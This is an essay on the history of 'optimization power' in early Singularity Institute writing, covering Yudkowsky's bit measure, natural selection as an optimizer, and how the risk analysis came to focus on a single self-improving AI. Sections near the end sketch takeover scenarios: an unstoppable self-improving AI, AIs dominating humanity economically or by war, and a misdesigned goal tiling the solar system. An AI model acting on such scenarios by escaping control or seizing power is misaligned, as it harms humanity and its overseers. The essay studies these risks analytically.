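# Optimization power in early Singularity Institute writing, and why its risk analysis centred on a single AI

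## What the Singularity Institute meant by an optimization process

An optimization process is any process that reliably produces outcomes that rank high in some ordering and would almost never arise by chance. Eliezer Yudkowsky developed this sense of the term in the early 2000s at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American nonprofit. He applied it to natural selection and human thinking, and expected it to apply to future artificial intelligence (AI) as well. He also proposed a way to measure the strength of such a process, which he called its optimization power.

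The definition doesn't require an optimization process to be a single thinking being. A breeding population can qualify, and apparently so can a company or an economy. Yet the possible catastrophes that the Institute's writers described mostly involved one AI that improves itself until nobody can stop it. Muehlhauser and Helm explain in a footnote to *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012) that they speak of a single AI "for simplicity" and lack the space to examine several.

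Yudkowsky founded the Institute in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It has called itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since January 2013, and now describes its original goal as speeding up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Between 2000 and 2003 Yudkowsky came to think that such an AI would not share human values unless somebody worked out how to make it do so, and the Institute moved most of its research onto that problem. It hoped to build what it called Friendly AI, a powerful AI that its designers had made safe and beneficial. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* collects the mission statements from the Institute's tax filings. The one for 2000 to 2006 reads "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The next two, which cover the years to 2012, add research and community-building but still name a self-modifying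 or self-improving AI. The Institute was therefore concerned with self-improving AI from the start, before Yudkowsky had the general concept of an optimization process.

Most of the Institute's writing on optimization itself is in blog posts that Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 for Overcoming Bias, a blog that the economist Robin Hanson had started two years earlier. Hanson and other readers argued with Yudkowsky in the comments, which contain several of the best points about the concept.

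### Where the idea came from

In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), a post largely about his earlier mistakes, Yudkowsky describes a long paper he drafted in 2002, "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", which dealt with how natural selection produced the human mind. He saw selection and intelligence as opposites, because selection is blind and has to try everything in reality, whereas intelligence looks ahead and tries things in imagination. After the draft went online, a reader, Emil Gilliam, remarked that Yudkowsky's picture of an AI looked a lot like his picture of a human. Yudkowsky replied that a "Completely Alien Mind Design" was probably too difficult for human engineers, who wouldn't understand it as they built it. He later thought this a bad excuse, like supposing that a flying machine needs feathers because one doesn't understand flight.

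Yudkowsky says, with some embarrassment, that a science-fiction story he was trying to write got him past this. The plot involved a physical effect that narrowed the range of things that could happen. It worked backwards through time: event C was bound to happen, so the earlier event B was bound to happen too, and so was A, which led to B. The effect involves no thinking, breeding or competition, but the world still ends up in one of a few special states, much as it does when a person plans or a species adapts. Until then he had only two examples to contrast, and the third made him ask what they all shared. His answer was a process that "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible".

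One of the examples is an imaginary device. This is less of a problem for a definition than it would be for a claim about the world, because the device only has to be imaginable to show that the class could include things other than minds and evolution.

Yudkowsky cared about the wording because it doesn't mention wanting. He writes that a goal is a "mentalistic object", and people who define intelligence as achieving goals tend to picture somebody inside who has them. They can then talk about the wisdom needed to judge between goals, or about an AI realizing that its goals aren't what the programmers meant. He thought such statements made no sense when applied to a physical process that merely narrows outcomes. In the comments, a reader called Roko objected that not every mind is an optimization process. Another reader preferred to say that not every optimization process is worthy of the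 name "mind", though both claims can be true. Towards the end of the post, Yudkowsky adds a model of the world and a utility function, which scores outcomes, to his description. This makes it much more specific than anything his three examples have in common.

He warns that he isn't sure what year any of this happened in, but other records narrow it down. According to Timelines, the Institute's circle first heard of the "Levels" draft in April 2002. By January 2004 Yudkowsky was using the new term in a mailing-list argument. Perry Metzger (2004), in *Re: Darwinian dynamics unlikely to apply to superintelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that intelligence is "a vastly faster optimization process". Metzger replies that evolution doesn't need genes, since companies, societies and investment strategies also evolve, and that competition would go on shaping even very intelligent beings. He was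 discussing companies and natural selection in the same terms, in reply to Yudkowsky, more than four years before the blog posts, though he didn't propose measuring a company's optimization power. That May, Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, said that "AI" was a misleading name for what he wanted to build and that "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate.

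### How the measure works

Yudkowsky set out the measure twice in the autumn of 2008, in *Optimization* (2008), and then at more length in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It needs two inputs. One is a preference ordering, a ranking of the possible outcomes from the point of view of the process, whether explicit or only implied by what the process does. The other is a baseline, the probability of each outcome if the process were absent. Then:

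1. List the possible outcomes with their baseline probabilities. (If they are all equally likely, it is enough to count them.)
2. Rank them in the preference ordering.
3. Find the outcome that actually came about, and add up the probabilities of every outcome that ranks at least as high, including that one. Call the total $p$.
4. Take the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal:

$\text{optimization power} = \log_2 \frac{1}{p}$

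Suppose a problem has 1,024 possible solutions, all equally likely to turn up in a blind draw, and the one found is the fourth best. Four solutions are at least that good, a share of 4/1,024, or 1/256. Since 256 is 2 to the power 8, the result scores 8 bits. The score is the same whether an engineer worked out the solution, a committee voted for it, or many generations of blind selection produced it. Each extra bit halves the share of solutions that are at least as good as the result, so the best solution would score 10 bits, one exactly halfway down the list would score 1, and the worst would score 0.

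The scale is logarithmic because the numbers would otherwise be too large to handle easily. Yudkowsky says that a process with 20 bits can hit a one-in-a-million target, which is a rounded figure; LessWrong's reference page *Optimization* (2024) calculates the logarithm as 19.9. Real products require far more optimization than that. One would need to shuffle the letters of a book far more than a trillion times to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. A Toyota Corolla contains something like $10^{29}$ atoms, and hardly any arrangements of them would make a vehicle at all, let alone one with a working air conditioner. Yudkowsky therefore calls the Corolla optimized, though not optimal, since faster and safer cars are possible. Even a mediocre car is among a tiny fraction of the things one could make from its atoms.

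The number of bits depends heavily on the baseline. In the example above, if one of the four best solutions would have come about one time in four anyway, the same result is worth 2 bits instead of 8. The baseline is obvious for a blind draw from a list, but far from obvious for an institution that has been part of the world for decades.

Yudkowsky also connects the measure with physics, because the formula computes a kind of negative entropy relative to a preference ordering. In his example, a switch decides whether the world survives, and you force it into the right position without knowing how it was set. Under the second law of thermodynamics, you must then move one bit of disorder somewhere else, for instance by radiating a photon of waste heat into space. You care enormously about the switch and not at all about the photon, so the outcome is better by your ranking even though total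 physical entropy has not fallen. Optimization is possible because preferences give some parts of the world more weight than others. A being that cared equally about every particle, including the waste heat, could never achieve a net improvement.

### When a system counts as an optimizer

The problem with a measure like this is that any outcome ranks first in some preference ordering. Flipping a coin 30 times produces one of about a billion possible strings. If we declare afterwards that someone wanted exactly that string, that person counts as having exerted 30 bits of optimization power.

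Yudkowsky's answer is a test of description length. Stating what a mind wants and how powerful it is should shorten your description of what happens next by more than the length of that statement. Otherwise, he writes in *Optimization*, there is "no predictive benefit to viewing a system as an optimization process". The coin fails this test because I have to spell out all 30 flips to say which string the hidden mind wanted, and mentioning the mind only makes the description longer. Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, passes. From the short description "It is trying to win, and it is very good", you can predict that the final position will be a win for Deep Blue, even though you could not have predicted any of its moves. By contrast, nobody can predict where the balls on a billiards table will end up without following the collisions.

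*Measuring Optimization Power* requires that describing a system as an optimizer shorten its description, and that no better description be available that avoids talk of optimization. A coin that always lands heads fails the second condition. One could say that it wants to land heads, but "it always lands heads" is just as good a description and doesn't mention wanting. Yudkowsky says that the second condition is met in practice when we can disturb a system enough to lose track of its intermediate steps and still predict where it will end up. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020), a later rival account, makes this feature part of the definition. It defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting points towards a small set of target states, despite disturbances along the way.

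Yudkowsky acknowledges that his test is about knowledge rather than physics. A sufficiently powerful mind could model a human brain mechanically, without ever mentioning what the human wanted, so whether something counts as an optimization process depends somewhat on the observer. The test also doesn't require finding a goal represented inside the system. If a description in terms of preferences predicts the behaviour of a thousand people acting together, and no simpler description does, they count as one optimization process under this test, even if none of them has those preferences.

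Hanson thought the test might still be too permissive. Without some limit on which preferences are plausible, he commented, "we might explain any behavior as the optimization of some preferences". The reply was that a preference counts only if it makes predictions in advance, or at least makes some outcomes more surprising than others. In Yudkowsky's account, you use some of your evidence to infer that an optimizer exists, some to guess its target and some to estimate its power. The remaining evidence has to fit the resulting hypothesis well enough to make up for the evidence you used.

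A reader raised a different objection under the October post, about the arithmetic. Suppose we know that any optimizer in the area would manage at least 100 bits, and we observe a 10-bit result. That result is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance alone would do that well only one time in 1,024, because an optimizer would have done far better. The reader compared the mistake to a fallacy about p-values in statistics, and the comparison seems fair. The bit count measures how unlikely a result this good or better would be without an optimizer. To conclude that a particular process was responsible, you also need to know how likely that process was to produce the result.

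### Power, effort and intelligence

The measure ignores how the search was done, and readers objected to this immediately. One pointed out that if time and resources are not counted, the "best" algorithm is usually to try every possibility. Another imagined trying to get as high as possible in two landscapes of the same size, one with a single hill and the other with many. Finding the highest of many peaks is harder than finding the top of a single hill, where one can just keep walking upwards. But if the two targets are equally small, both searches get the same score.

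Yudkowsky accepted the description but denied that it was a defect. He replied that effort depends on the searcher, and that a problem that looks hard to one mind may be a short program to another. He was measuring only the size of the target. A much later commenter on the same post distinguished power, which you observe when you live among minds and don't care how each of them works inside, from effort, which you study when you do care. The engineer, the committee and the blind selection all scored 8 bits because the measure ignores method.

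Yudkowsky proposed a stricter measure for intelligence, which was optimization power divided by the resources used. A senior AI researcher had once suggested to him that an AI's intelligence might be measured by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. Yudkowsky objected that these are resources, so using more of them to get the same result should count as less intelligence. He borrowed a remark by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who said that programmers should regard lines of code as lines spent, not lines produced. By Yudkowsky's measure, natural selection is powerful but stupid. It has made butterflies, which human engineers cannot, but it needed a whole planet and an immense length of time, and the engineers are catching up fast.

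Yudkowsky also counted breadth as part of intelligence. Deep Blue was superb at chess but could do nothing else. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human who watches both can learn to build either. *Measuring Optimization Power* ends with his full definition of intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Parts of this definition had precedents. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), he reviews the definitions from psychologists and dictionaries among the 71 compiled by the AI researcher Shane Legg, and dismisses them as black boxes with human parts inside. He then quotes some by AI researchers that are closer to his own. Ray Kurzweil's includes efficiency, as the optimal use of limited resources, while Legg and Marcus Hutter's includes breadth, as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

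Hanson remarked that it was "not yet clear what distinguishes this from wealth and power", which also let people achieve unlikely things. Yudkowsky answered that he did not equate intelligence with raw bits in some arbitrary domain. That is a reasonable answer about intelligence, but it concedes that wealth and power may well confer optimization power, which was the quantity that mattered for danger. In *Optimization* he says that a powerful optimization process is the "necessary and sufficient" concept for discussing an AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale. If a machine's actions wipe out humanity, "you are still dead", even if somebody insists that the machine is merely mechanical and not really intelligent. An AI that can barely steer the future cannot do much good or much harm. Although Yudkowsky is writing about AI, his reasoning seems to apply to anything that steers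 the future strongly enough.

The Institute's later texts distinguish less clearly between optimization power and intelligence. Muehlhauser and Helm use "optimization power" for the ability to fulfil goals in a wide variety of environments, a definition that already includes breadth, and say that the idea applies to any agent, "human, animal, machine, or otherwise". (They prefer "machine superoptimizer" to "superintelligence" because people associate intelligence with good qualities, such as modesty and honesty, that a machine could lack.) MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013) likewise adopts Legg and Hutter's definition and calls it the "optimization power" concept of intelligence. These texts treat optimization power as a property of agents, whereas in 2008 it was a property of processes. An agent, in the usual sense, is a single system that models the world and chooses actions to reach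 its goals. Natural selection fits the 2008 wording well but fits the later wording badly, as an economy would.

### What the measure cannot do

Yudkowsky writes that for "the vast majority of real-world problems" we won't be able to calculate exact optimization powers, just as we can't do perfect probabilistic reasoning over every hypothesis. He offers the formula as a gold standard for rougher methods to approximate. Most statements that one thing has more optimization power than another, including his own, are therefore judgements rather than measurements.

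Judging plans is harder than judging results. A good plan can fail through bad luck, so one has to ask how many other plans had an equal or higher expected value. This requires probabilities and a measure of how much better each outcome is than the next, not just a ranking. If the planner knows more than the measurer, the measurer will use worse probabilities and score the plan too low. Yudkowsky suggests that the main sign of this is a planner who keeps doing better on average than the measurer expected.

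Some systems have no ranking to measure against. In evolutionary biology, one version of a gene, A, can displace B, which displaces C, which displaces A again. Every version then counts as at least as good as every other, so the share in step 3 is 100% and the score is zero. Yudkowsky says that one can't interpret such a system as optimizing while it goes through its cycles. A reader, Lara Foster, thought this might rule out people, since someone without security works hard to get it, finds it boring, looks for adventure, and then wants security again. Others replied that changing your choice as your circumstances change is not inconsistent. A prisoner offered food, water or a book every few hours, for example, will not pick the same thing each time. Yudkowsky granted that human minds are "hacks" and poor examples of consistent optimizers. The concept therefore fits people only approximately,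 and an imperfect fit would not by itself put an institution in a different class.

The formula for optimization power assigns a number to a result, but it doesn't determine how much credit goes to the optimizer and how much to whoever built it. Yudkowsky noticed a version of this problem with Deep Blue. Its programmers wrote the program once, and it then won games with little or no further work from them. The program itself, however, had to solve a new optimization problem in each game.

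A reader named Will asked under the September post whether it made sense to speak of one really powerful optimization process. He argued that how good a car a man builds depends on the society around him as well as on the man himself. The same man, with the same genes, would hit very different targets in the early 1900s and today. Will thought he might manage some sort of motor vehicle himself if he had a workshop, the internet and a junkyard, but perhaps a wooden bicycle on a desert island.

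Yudkowsky replied that this was one of his reasons for saying "optimization processes" rather than just "optimizer". He wrote that no single person or team could produce a nuclear power plant from nothing, because "it takes an economy and a history of science", even if much of the extra work comes in the last stage. One shouldn't read too much into a short remark in a comment thread, but it shows that in September 2008 he did not think only individual minds had optimization power. He chose a term that also covered work spread over millions of people and several centuries.

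One question in the comments that followed was whether anyone could ever say that a wagon in 1850 takes better optimization processes than a car in 1950, or only more of them. Will proposed a harder case, in which two identical computers running identical software are locked underground on the Moon. One has enough energy within reach to work its way out and the other does not, so they differ hugely in their ability to affect the future. Either the energy is part of the process or two equally good optimizers have unequal power, and Will wanted to know how much of the universe one has to include before the measure gives a unique answer. Yudkowsky's definition does not settle this. He had told Will that he also chose the wording because he wanted to describe natural selection, which has no builder to credit.

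## Natural selection: an optimizer without a mind

Natural selection was Yudkowsky's standard example of an optimization process that isn't an agent. When members of a population reproduce with small variations, the variants that leave more copies become more common. Over many generations, this builds structures such as eyes and wings, which random assembly would almost never produce. When he explained this improbability to general audiences, somebody usually objected that creationists make the same argument when they say that shaking a box of atoms won't produce a rabbit. Yudkowsky replies in *Optimization* that creationists are right about the box but overlook natural selection, which keeps some chance mutations and eliminates others non-randomly.

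Most of his writing on selection dates from November 2007, ten months before he published the measure in bits. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had made the basic point in 1995.

### An algorithm that runs on any material

Dennett's *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) treats natural selection as an algorithm, a formal procedure that yields a certain sort of result whenever it is carried out. Dennett describes three features of algorithms. "Substrate neutrality" means that the procedure doesn't depend on a particular material. Long division works as well in skywriting as in pencil, because its power is "due to its logical structure, not the causal powers of the materials". "Underlying mindlessness" means that each step is simple enough for "a dutiful idiot" to perform, even if the overall result is brilliant. "Guaranteed results" means that an algorithm always produces its result if every step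 is carried out correctly.

Darwin had few ideas about how inheritance worked, and those he had were wrong, but he could still see that certain effects would follow if certain conditions held. Dennett compares this with annealing, in which a blacksmith repeatedly heats and cools a piece of metal. Each heating breaks up some of the badly arranged crystals, and they settle into a stronger arrangement as the metal cools. Computer scientists borrowed the procedure to search for solutions to problems, with no metal or heat involved. Gardner and Conlon (2013) extended substrate neutrality to cosmology, using the standard mathematics of evolutionary biology to formulate the hypothesis that universes produce daughter universes through black holes.

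The guarantee is weaker than it sounds. A coin-tossing tournament with 1,024 entrants is certain to produce somebody who has won ten tosses in a row. On its own, the winner's record counts as 10 bits, but the winner is no more likely than anyone else to win the next toss. A tennis tournament tends to find the best player, though not always, and the winner will probably play well next week too. Dennett says natural selection is more like the tennis tournament. He adds that an algorithm can have produced human beings without being an algorithm *for* producing them, and that a second run would almost certainly turn out differently.

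### How fast a useful gene spreads

Yudkowsky wanted to show that one can calculate what selection is able to do, and that the answers are modest. His *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007) speaks of "evolutions" in the plural because each breeding population has its own, and fox evolution works against rabbit evolution. Suppose that carriers of a new mutation have, on average, 1.03 times as many children as everyone else. Biologists write this 3% advantage as $s = 0.03$. For a population of size $N$, two approximations then hold:

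$\text{chance of spreading to everyone} \approx 2s$

$\text{generations needed, if it spreads} \approx \frac{2 \ln N}{s}$

The chance is 6%, so this very useful mutation dies out 94 times in 100, usually because its first few carriers are unlucky. (In the comments on a 2011 rerun of the post, a reader supplied a fuller formula, which gives 5.8%.) In a population of 100,000, the mutation would take about 768 generations to spread (twice the natural logarithm of $N$, which is 11.51, divided by 0.03), or some 19,000 years at 25 years per human generation. Population size affects this time much less than the size of the advantage does. A population of 500,000 would need only 875 generations, while a gene with a 1% advantage would take 2,763 generations to spread through a million people.

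Genes spread slowly because they are copied only when an organism reproduces. Yudkowsky imagines Henry Ford having to build one car, sell it, buy the parts for 1.01 more cars, and repeat the process until he reached a million. The real Ford could attract investors, and other firms could copy him.

Adaptations with several parts take even longer to evolve. Suppose gene B gives a 5% advantage, but only to animals that also carry gene A. While 1% of the population carries A, B's average advantage is 0.05% and its chance of spreading is 0.1%. In practice A has to become common before B can start to spread, and B has to become common before any improvement that depends on it can.

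### Price's equation and the conditions for adaptation

Metzger had argued that competition over limited resources would always create selection pressure. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), Yudkowsky asks how much pressure. He uses an equation named after the population geneticist George Price, which in its simplest form reads:

$\Delta \bar{z} = \operatorname{cov}(v, z)$

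Here $z$ is a characteristic, such as height, and $\Delta \bar{z}$ is the change in its average from one generation to the next. Relative fitness, $v$, is an individual's number of offspring divided by the population average. The covariance measures how much $z$ and $v$ vary together. The average rises to the extent that individuals with more of the characteristic leave more offspring than others.

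To apply this to a gene, let $z$ be 1 for carriers and 0 for everyone else. If half the population carries the gene with the 3% advantage, the carriers' share rises from 50% to about 50.7% in one generation. If only 1% carry it, the share rises to 1.03%. The gene is equally useful in both populations, but selection changes the second less because it has much less variation.

The equation contains nothing about the future or about the good of the species. Yudkowsky's example is a "Frodo gene", named after the hobbit, that saves its whole species from extinction. Everyone benefits equally, so the covariance is zero and the gene doesn't become any more common. If the carriers die in the attempt, it becomes rarer. (The simple equation also assumes that offspring inherit the characteristic straightforwardly. If better food makes a whole generation taller, one has to add a correction term.)

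Yudkowsky concludes that competition and limited resources are not enough. According to him, selection produces complex adaptations when:

1. entities replicate;
2. their characteristics vary substantially;
3. their rates of reproduction vary substantially;
4. the characteristics and the rates stay correlated;
5. offspring inherit the characteristics accurately over many generations;
6. new births frequently replace a large part of the breeding population;
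7. all of this continues through many rounds.

Stars fail the test because they don't pass on their traits to other stars. A star that burns for longer is more likely to be visible tonight, but other stars don't inherit its long life, so astronomers shouldn't expect to find intricate mechanisms inside stars for staying alight. Yudkowsky thought that firms fail too, because they inherit too little from their parent firms. Tiny self-copying machines might pass, but their designers could prevent that by encrypting the machines' instructions, so that any copying error would scramble them completely.

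A commenter replied that selection can matter a great deal without producing anything complex. If someone built self-copying machines with a circuit that limits their copying, and an error disabled the circuit in one machine, its descendants would multiply without limit after only one step of selection. This seems right. The seven conditions describe when selection will produce something intricate, but they don't establish when it will do harm.

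### Power without foresight or goodwill

The posts repeatedly warn readers against imagining somebody in charge of evolution. Yudkowsky writes in *An Alien God* (2007) that "there's no one to argue with". Old elephants starve when their last set of teeth wears out. They won't breed again, so a gene that gave them a painless death would have no reproductive advantage. The human retina has its light-sensitive cells behind the nerves, which leaves a blind spot. An engineer would turn it round, but no single mutation can rearrange the cells and the nerves at once, and an animal with a half-converted eye is blind. The process is driven only by a correlation between genes and reproduction, which over millions of years "adds up to something very powerful".

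Selection can even destroy the population it acts on. *Evolving to Extinction* (2007) compares a group in which each mother has three daughters and a son with one in which each mother has two of each. The first group will have 50% more grandchildren, but selection still pushes it back towards equal numbers of sons and daughters. When males are scarce, each son fathers more children, so parents who produce sons leave more descendants. Some mice carry a gene with a more extreme effect on the male sex chromosome, which makes all of a carrier's offspring male carriers. It leaves twice as many copies as its rival, even as females run out. Yudkowsky suggests that competition between separate groups of mice may keep the gene rare, and that in a single interbreeding population it could take over and drive the species extinct.

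One passage in the same post discusses human extinction without involving AI. Psychologists have found that people are less likely to help a stranger in trouble when other bystanders are present. Yudkowsky speculates that this could have evolved through an arms race to be the last to step forward. He says that humanity faces several extinction threats, that hardly anyone is doing anything about them, and that we may be evolving to extinction now. This is a guess about human psychology, but it shows that in 2007 he could describe a catastrophe that a whole population causes without anyone intending it.

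He also noticed that an optimizer's products needn't share its target. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), he writes that selection within a species works on reproductive success alone, so even a steel skin would be pointless if it reduced an animal's reproductive capacity by 1%. Yet the brains that selection produced don't pursue reproductive success as such, as the invention of condoms shows.

### Why Yudkowsky called it stupid

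To show how inefficient selection is, Yudkowsky compares it with a human programmer, who can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. People can plan one part in anticipation of another and change several at once. He counts only three known occasions on which evolution has produced a freely rotating wheel, all microscopic. One reader answered that blind trial and error may still be worthwhile when each trial takes few resources, as on a computer. Yudkowsky agreed for small, clearly specified problems, but said that such methods fail on larger designs because the number of possibilities grows too fast.

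He also tried to express the limit in bits in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007). He reasoned that if half of each generation fails to reproduce, the gene pool can gain at most 1 bit per generation. Mammals miscopy about one DNA base in 100 million, and he assumed that removing each harmful error costs one death. Selection could then protect only about 100 million bases, and at 2 bits per base the meaningful part of the human genome would fit into 25 megabytes. But his simulation didn't reproduce the result, and he added a warning to the top of the post. According to LessWrong's summary of the discussion, the assumption about deaths caused the failure. The organisms that die tend to carry more harmful mutations than average, so one death can remove several.

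Biologists have since made this kind of measurement more rigorous. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, compare the probabilities of different outcomes under selection with those in the same population without it. This provides a baseline, which is hard to find for an institution. In their simplest model, a new gene that made no difference to reproduction would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of taking over a population of 100,000. A 3% advantage raises the chance to 6%, a shift of about 0.67 bits by their formula. Yudkowsky's formula would give 16.6 bits for a gene that succeeded. The figures differ mostly because Hledík and colleagues average over all cases, including the 94% in which the gene disappears.

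They also prove that the most information a population can gain in a generation depends on its size as well as on how much fitness varies. Older, stricter limits assumed strong selection, which is inefficient because much of its effect is on how a population changes rather than where it ends up. Weak selection on many genes at once is far more efficient. In one simulation, a population of just 40 maintained about 88 bits across 1,000 genes. The figure of 768 generations is therefore a fair estimate for one gene but a poor guide to how much selection can do in total in that time.

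Natural selection is still far too slow to compete with human planning. Yudkowsky notes in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* (2008) that people now make an enormous range of things too quickly for selection to play any significant role. This is a good reason not to worry much about how selection will change human bodies in the next century, but a weaker one for anything that breeds quickly. The formula counts generations rather than years, and 768 one-hour generations take 32 days.

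### Does selection prefer anything?

Yudkowsky's measure needs a preference ordering, and he writes in the 2008 post that selection "prefers more efficient replicators". He grants that this is an approximation, since selection has no consistent utility function. But if we learn which replicators are more efficient only by seeing which ones spread, this preference would fit any result, just as we could match any 30 coin flips to an imaginary mind that wanted exactly that sequence.

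Philosophers of biology have long argued over the same problem with the word "fitness". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* explains that if the word just means a high rate of reproduction, then "the fittest leave the most offspring" is true by definition and explains nothing. Biologists have often defined fitness this way. The most widely accepted reply is that fitness is a propensity, like fragility. A glass can be fragile without ever breaking, and a fit animal can be unlucky and leave no young. On this view, fitness explains reproduction the way a tennis player's skill explains a run of wins, whereas the coin-toss champion has no skill that explains the wins.

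The propensity is harder to define exactly. The average number of offspring is not enough. If one organism has two offspring every year and another alternates between one and three, their averages are equal, but after two generations the first line has four members and the second has three. One proposal subtracts a correction for such variation, but the correction differs from case to case, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the list of corrections may be endless, because each strategy for reproducing leads to counter-strategies. Another proposal defines fitness as the long-run growth of all an organism's possible lines of descent, but this settles on a definite value only under certain conditions.

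Yudkowsky's own test is less demanding. It requires only that a preference make some outcomes more surprising than others, and natural selection's preference does. If selection ranked outcomes by the good of the species, most species would produce many more females than males. If it ranks them by each parent's genetic contribution, the numbers should be roughly equal, as biologists find even in species whose males leave after mating. The same ranking implies that a rattlesnake's rattle could not have evolved for the benefit of the humans it warns.

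His further condition, that no better description avoids talk of optimization, is harder to meet. Price's equation describes changes in gene frequencies perfectly well without mentioning optimization. But for a finished organ such as an eye, it is much quicker to say that it is good for seeing than to list millions of years of covariances. The two descriptions can also be compatible, since Gardner and Conlon establish mathematical correspondences between Price's equation and an optimization program in their model of breeding universes.

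So "preference" seems to be more than a metaphor here, but only within narrow limits. In a LessWrong discussion, *Evolution is an observation, not a process* (2024), one contributor admits they can't say what evolution is optimizing towards in a way that would let anyone predict what happens. That is probably correct for evolution as a whole. Selection ranks only the variants competing in one population at one time, and the ranking can change as the population does. We can score a change from one rabbit gene to another, but no single ordering covers both rabbit and fox genes, because a gene that helps foxes catch more rabbits ranks high among foxes but is bad for rabbits.

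## The self-improving AI: how the general concept became one agent

From 2004 onwards, Yudkowsky was mainly interested in building an optimization process that, unlike natural selection, would have a target people chose beforehand and enough power to determine what happened to everybody. He kept the general vocabulary of optimization, but over the next eight years he and his colleagues increasingly, if unevenly, used it for a single agent with a goal of its own.

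### One machine to act for everybody

In May 2004, Yudkowsky suggested that "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" was a better name than "AI" for what he wanted to build, but he didn't mean that an institution might do the job. He imagined one project that would solve the technical problems and launch a superintelligence before anyone else threw together a system that could only improve itself. The project had to preserve the system's goal while the system rewrote its own code, and it had to choose something good for the system to do. He thought the hardest part was designing a framework for goals that wouldn't automatically wipe out humanity. An AI trained to make people smile, for instance, might cover the solar system with tiny smiling faces. He listed directed evolution, in which nothing keeps the target fixed as the system changes, among several much easier ways to cause human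 extinction.

He wanted the AI to carry out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it has a diamond in it, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A doesn't really help him. The AI would work out what Fred would choose if he knew better, do the same for everyone else, and act where the results agreed. A strong and clear preference among 10% of people might outweigh a weak and muddled one among 60%, so this wasn't majority voting. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, it was supposed to call a programmer or shut itself down instead of guessing.

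So a single optimizing machine would turn everyone's conflicting wishes into decisions, a job we normally leave to parliaments and markets.

Yet Yudkowsky didn't think of the self-improving AI as an expected utility maximizer, an idealized agent that scores outcomes with one consistent function and picks the action with the highest expected score. In a message to the SL4 mailing list that June, he wrote that humans aren't expected utility maximizers, so one can't simply copy their utility function into a machine. Telling the machine to satisfy people's preferences would be dangerous, because it could alter people until they were easy to satisfy. He wanted the machine to treat its own decisions as an approximation to what humankind would decide, which he considered a more general question than what humankind would want. He noted that the original mathematics of expected utility starts with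 decisions that obey certain consistency rules and deduces wants from them. People's decisions needn't obey those rules, and he admitted he wasn't sure how to define the more general procedure formally.

Bill Hibbard, an early critic, had his own proposal for an AI that would recognize human happiness and learn to promote it. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) asked what would happen if the Institute's proposed machine failed to find a coherent answer and decided not to create any superintelligent minds, since other people could still create them. He inferred that the Institute meant to build AI before anybody else, which he found hard to imagine when its competitors included Google, IBM, Microsoft and the US Department of Defense. If the Institute succeeded, he expected the American government to take over the project.

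Hibbard also thought that the machine would need something like reinforcement learning, in which rewards guide a system's development. His reason was that nature's two examples of intelligence, human brains and evolution, both depend on it, and he remarked in passing that "we might add human society as a third". He didn't go on to ask what a society optimizes for or whether it could be dangerous, but he had classed society with brains and evolution in a critique of the Institute's own plan.

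### Choosing one process out of many

The concept plays a larger part in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter drafted by Yudkowsky (2006). It was published in 2008 in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković. In the chapter, Yudkowsky says that one can predict an optimizer's result without predicting its steps, a point he later illustrated with Deep Blue. His example here is a friend driving him to the airport through a city Yudkowsky doesn't know.

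Yudkowsky introduced the concept to deal with what he called the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake, the mistake of concluding that the future will be full of city-sized cheesecakes because a superintelligence could make them. The superintelligence would also have to want to make them. He thought that even the division into capability and motive was a human way of looking at the matter, and that it was more general to talk about a process and its target.

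Yudkowsky asks readers to picture a map of all possible minds, with every human in a tiny circle in one corner, to discourage them from guessing an AI's motives from their own. The map is part of a larger space of optimization processes, which includes natural selection outside the region of minds. He doesn't say where a company or a government would go in this space.

The space is so large that nobody can say what AIs in general will do. The task is therefore "choosing into existence some particular powerful optimization process" whose good effects we have sound reasons to expect. The concept is still as broad as before, but the problem is now to pick a single item from the space. That makes sense for something engineers design, but not for something like an economy, which nobody selects from a range of options and switches on.

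Yudkowsky briefly considers a world with several AIs. If they were about as capable as human geniuses, he writes, the situation would resemble a conflict between nations. The AIs might wipe out humanity in a war, or they might come to dominate the world economically and control its future for purposes that seem worthless to us, which he also counts as an existential catastrophe. But he lists this scenario among several unreliable metaphors because it is modelled on the differences between individual people, and he doubts that AI would advance all the way from amoeba to village idiot and then stop at genius.

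The chapter also cites the first communists as an example of well-meaning people who caused enormous harm. Yudkowsky writes that they were idealists who expected workers' lives to improve. He uses the example to warn programmers that they might build their favourite political system into an AI and get something quite different from what they expected. It could also be read as a case of a social system producing results that none of its founders wanted.

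The case for concentrating on one AI rests on what he calls a first-mover effect, in which the outcome depends mainly on whichever mind first reaches some threshold, such as the ability to keep improving itself. His example is *Homo sapiens*, which was only slightly ahead of the chimpanzees and ended up with all the technology. This is good evidence that a small lead can be decisive, but weaker evidence about single agents, because *Homo sapiens* is a species whose members have fought one another for much of their history. He was also less committed to the one-AI scenario than later summaries might suggest. He thought that if AI improved without sudden jumps, it should be possible to change strategy and try to make most AIs Friendly.

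### The argument from recursion

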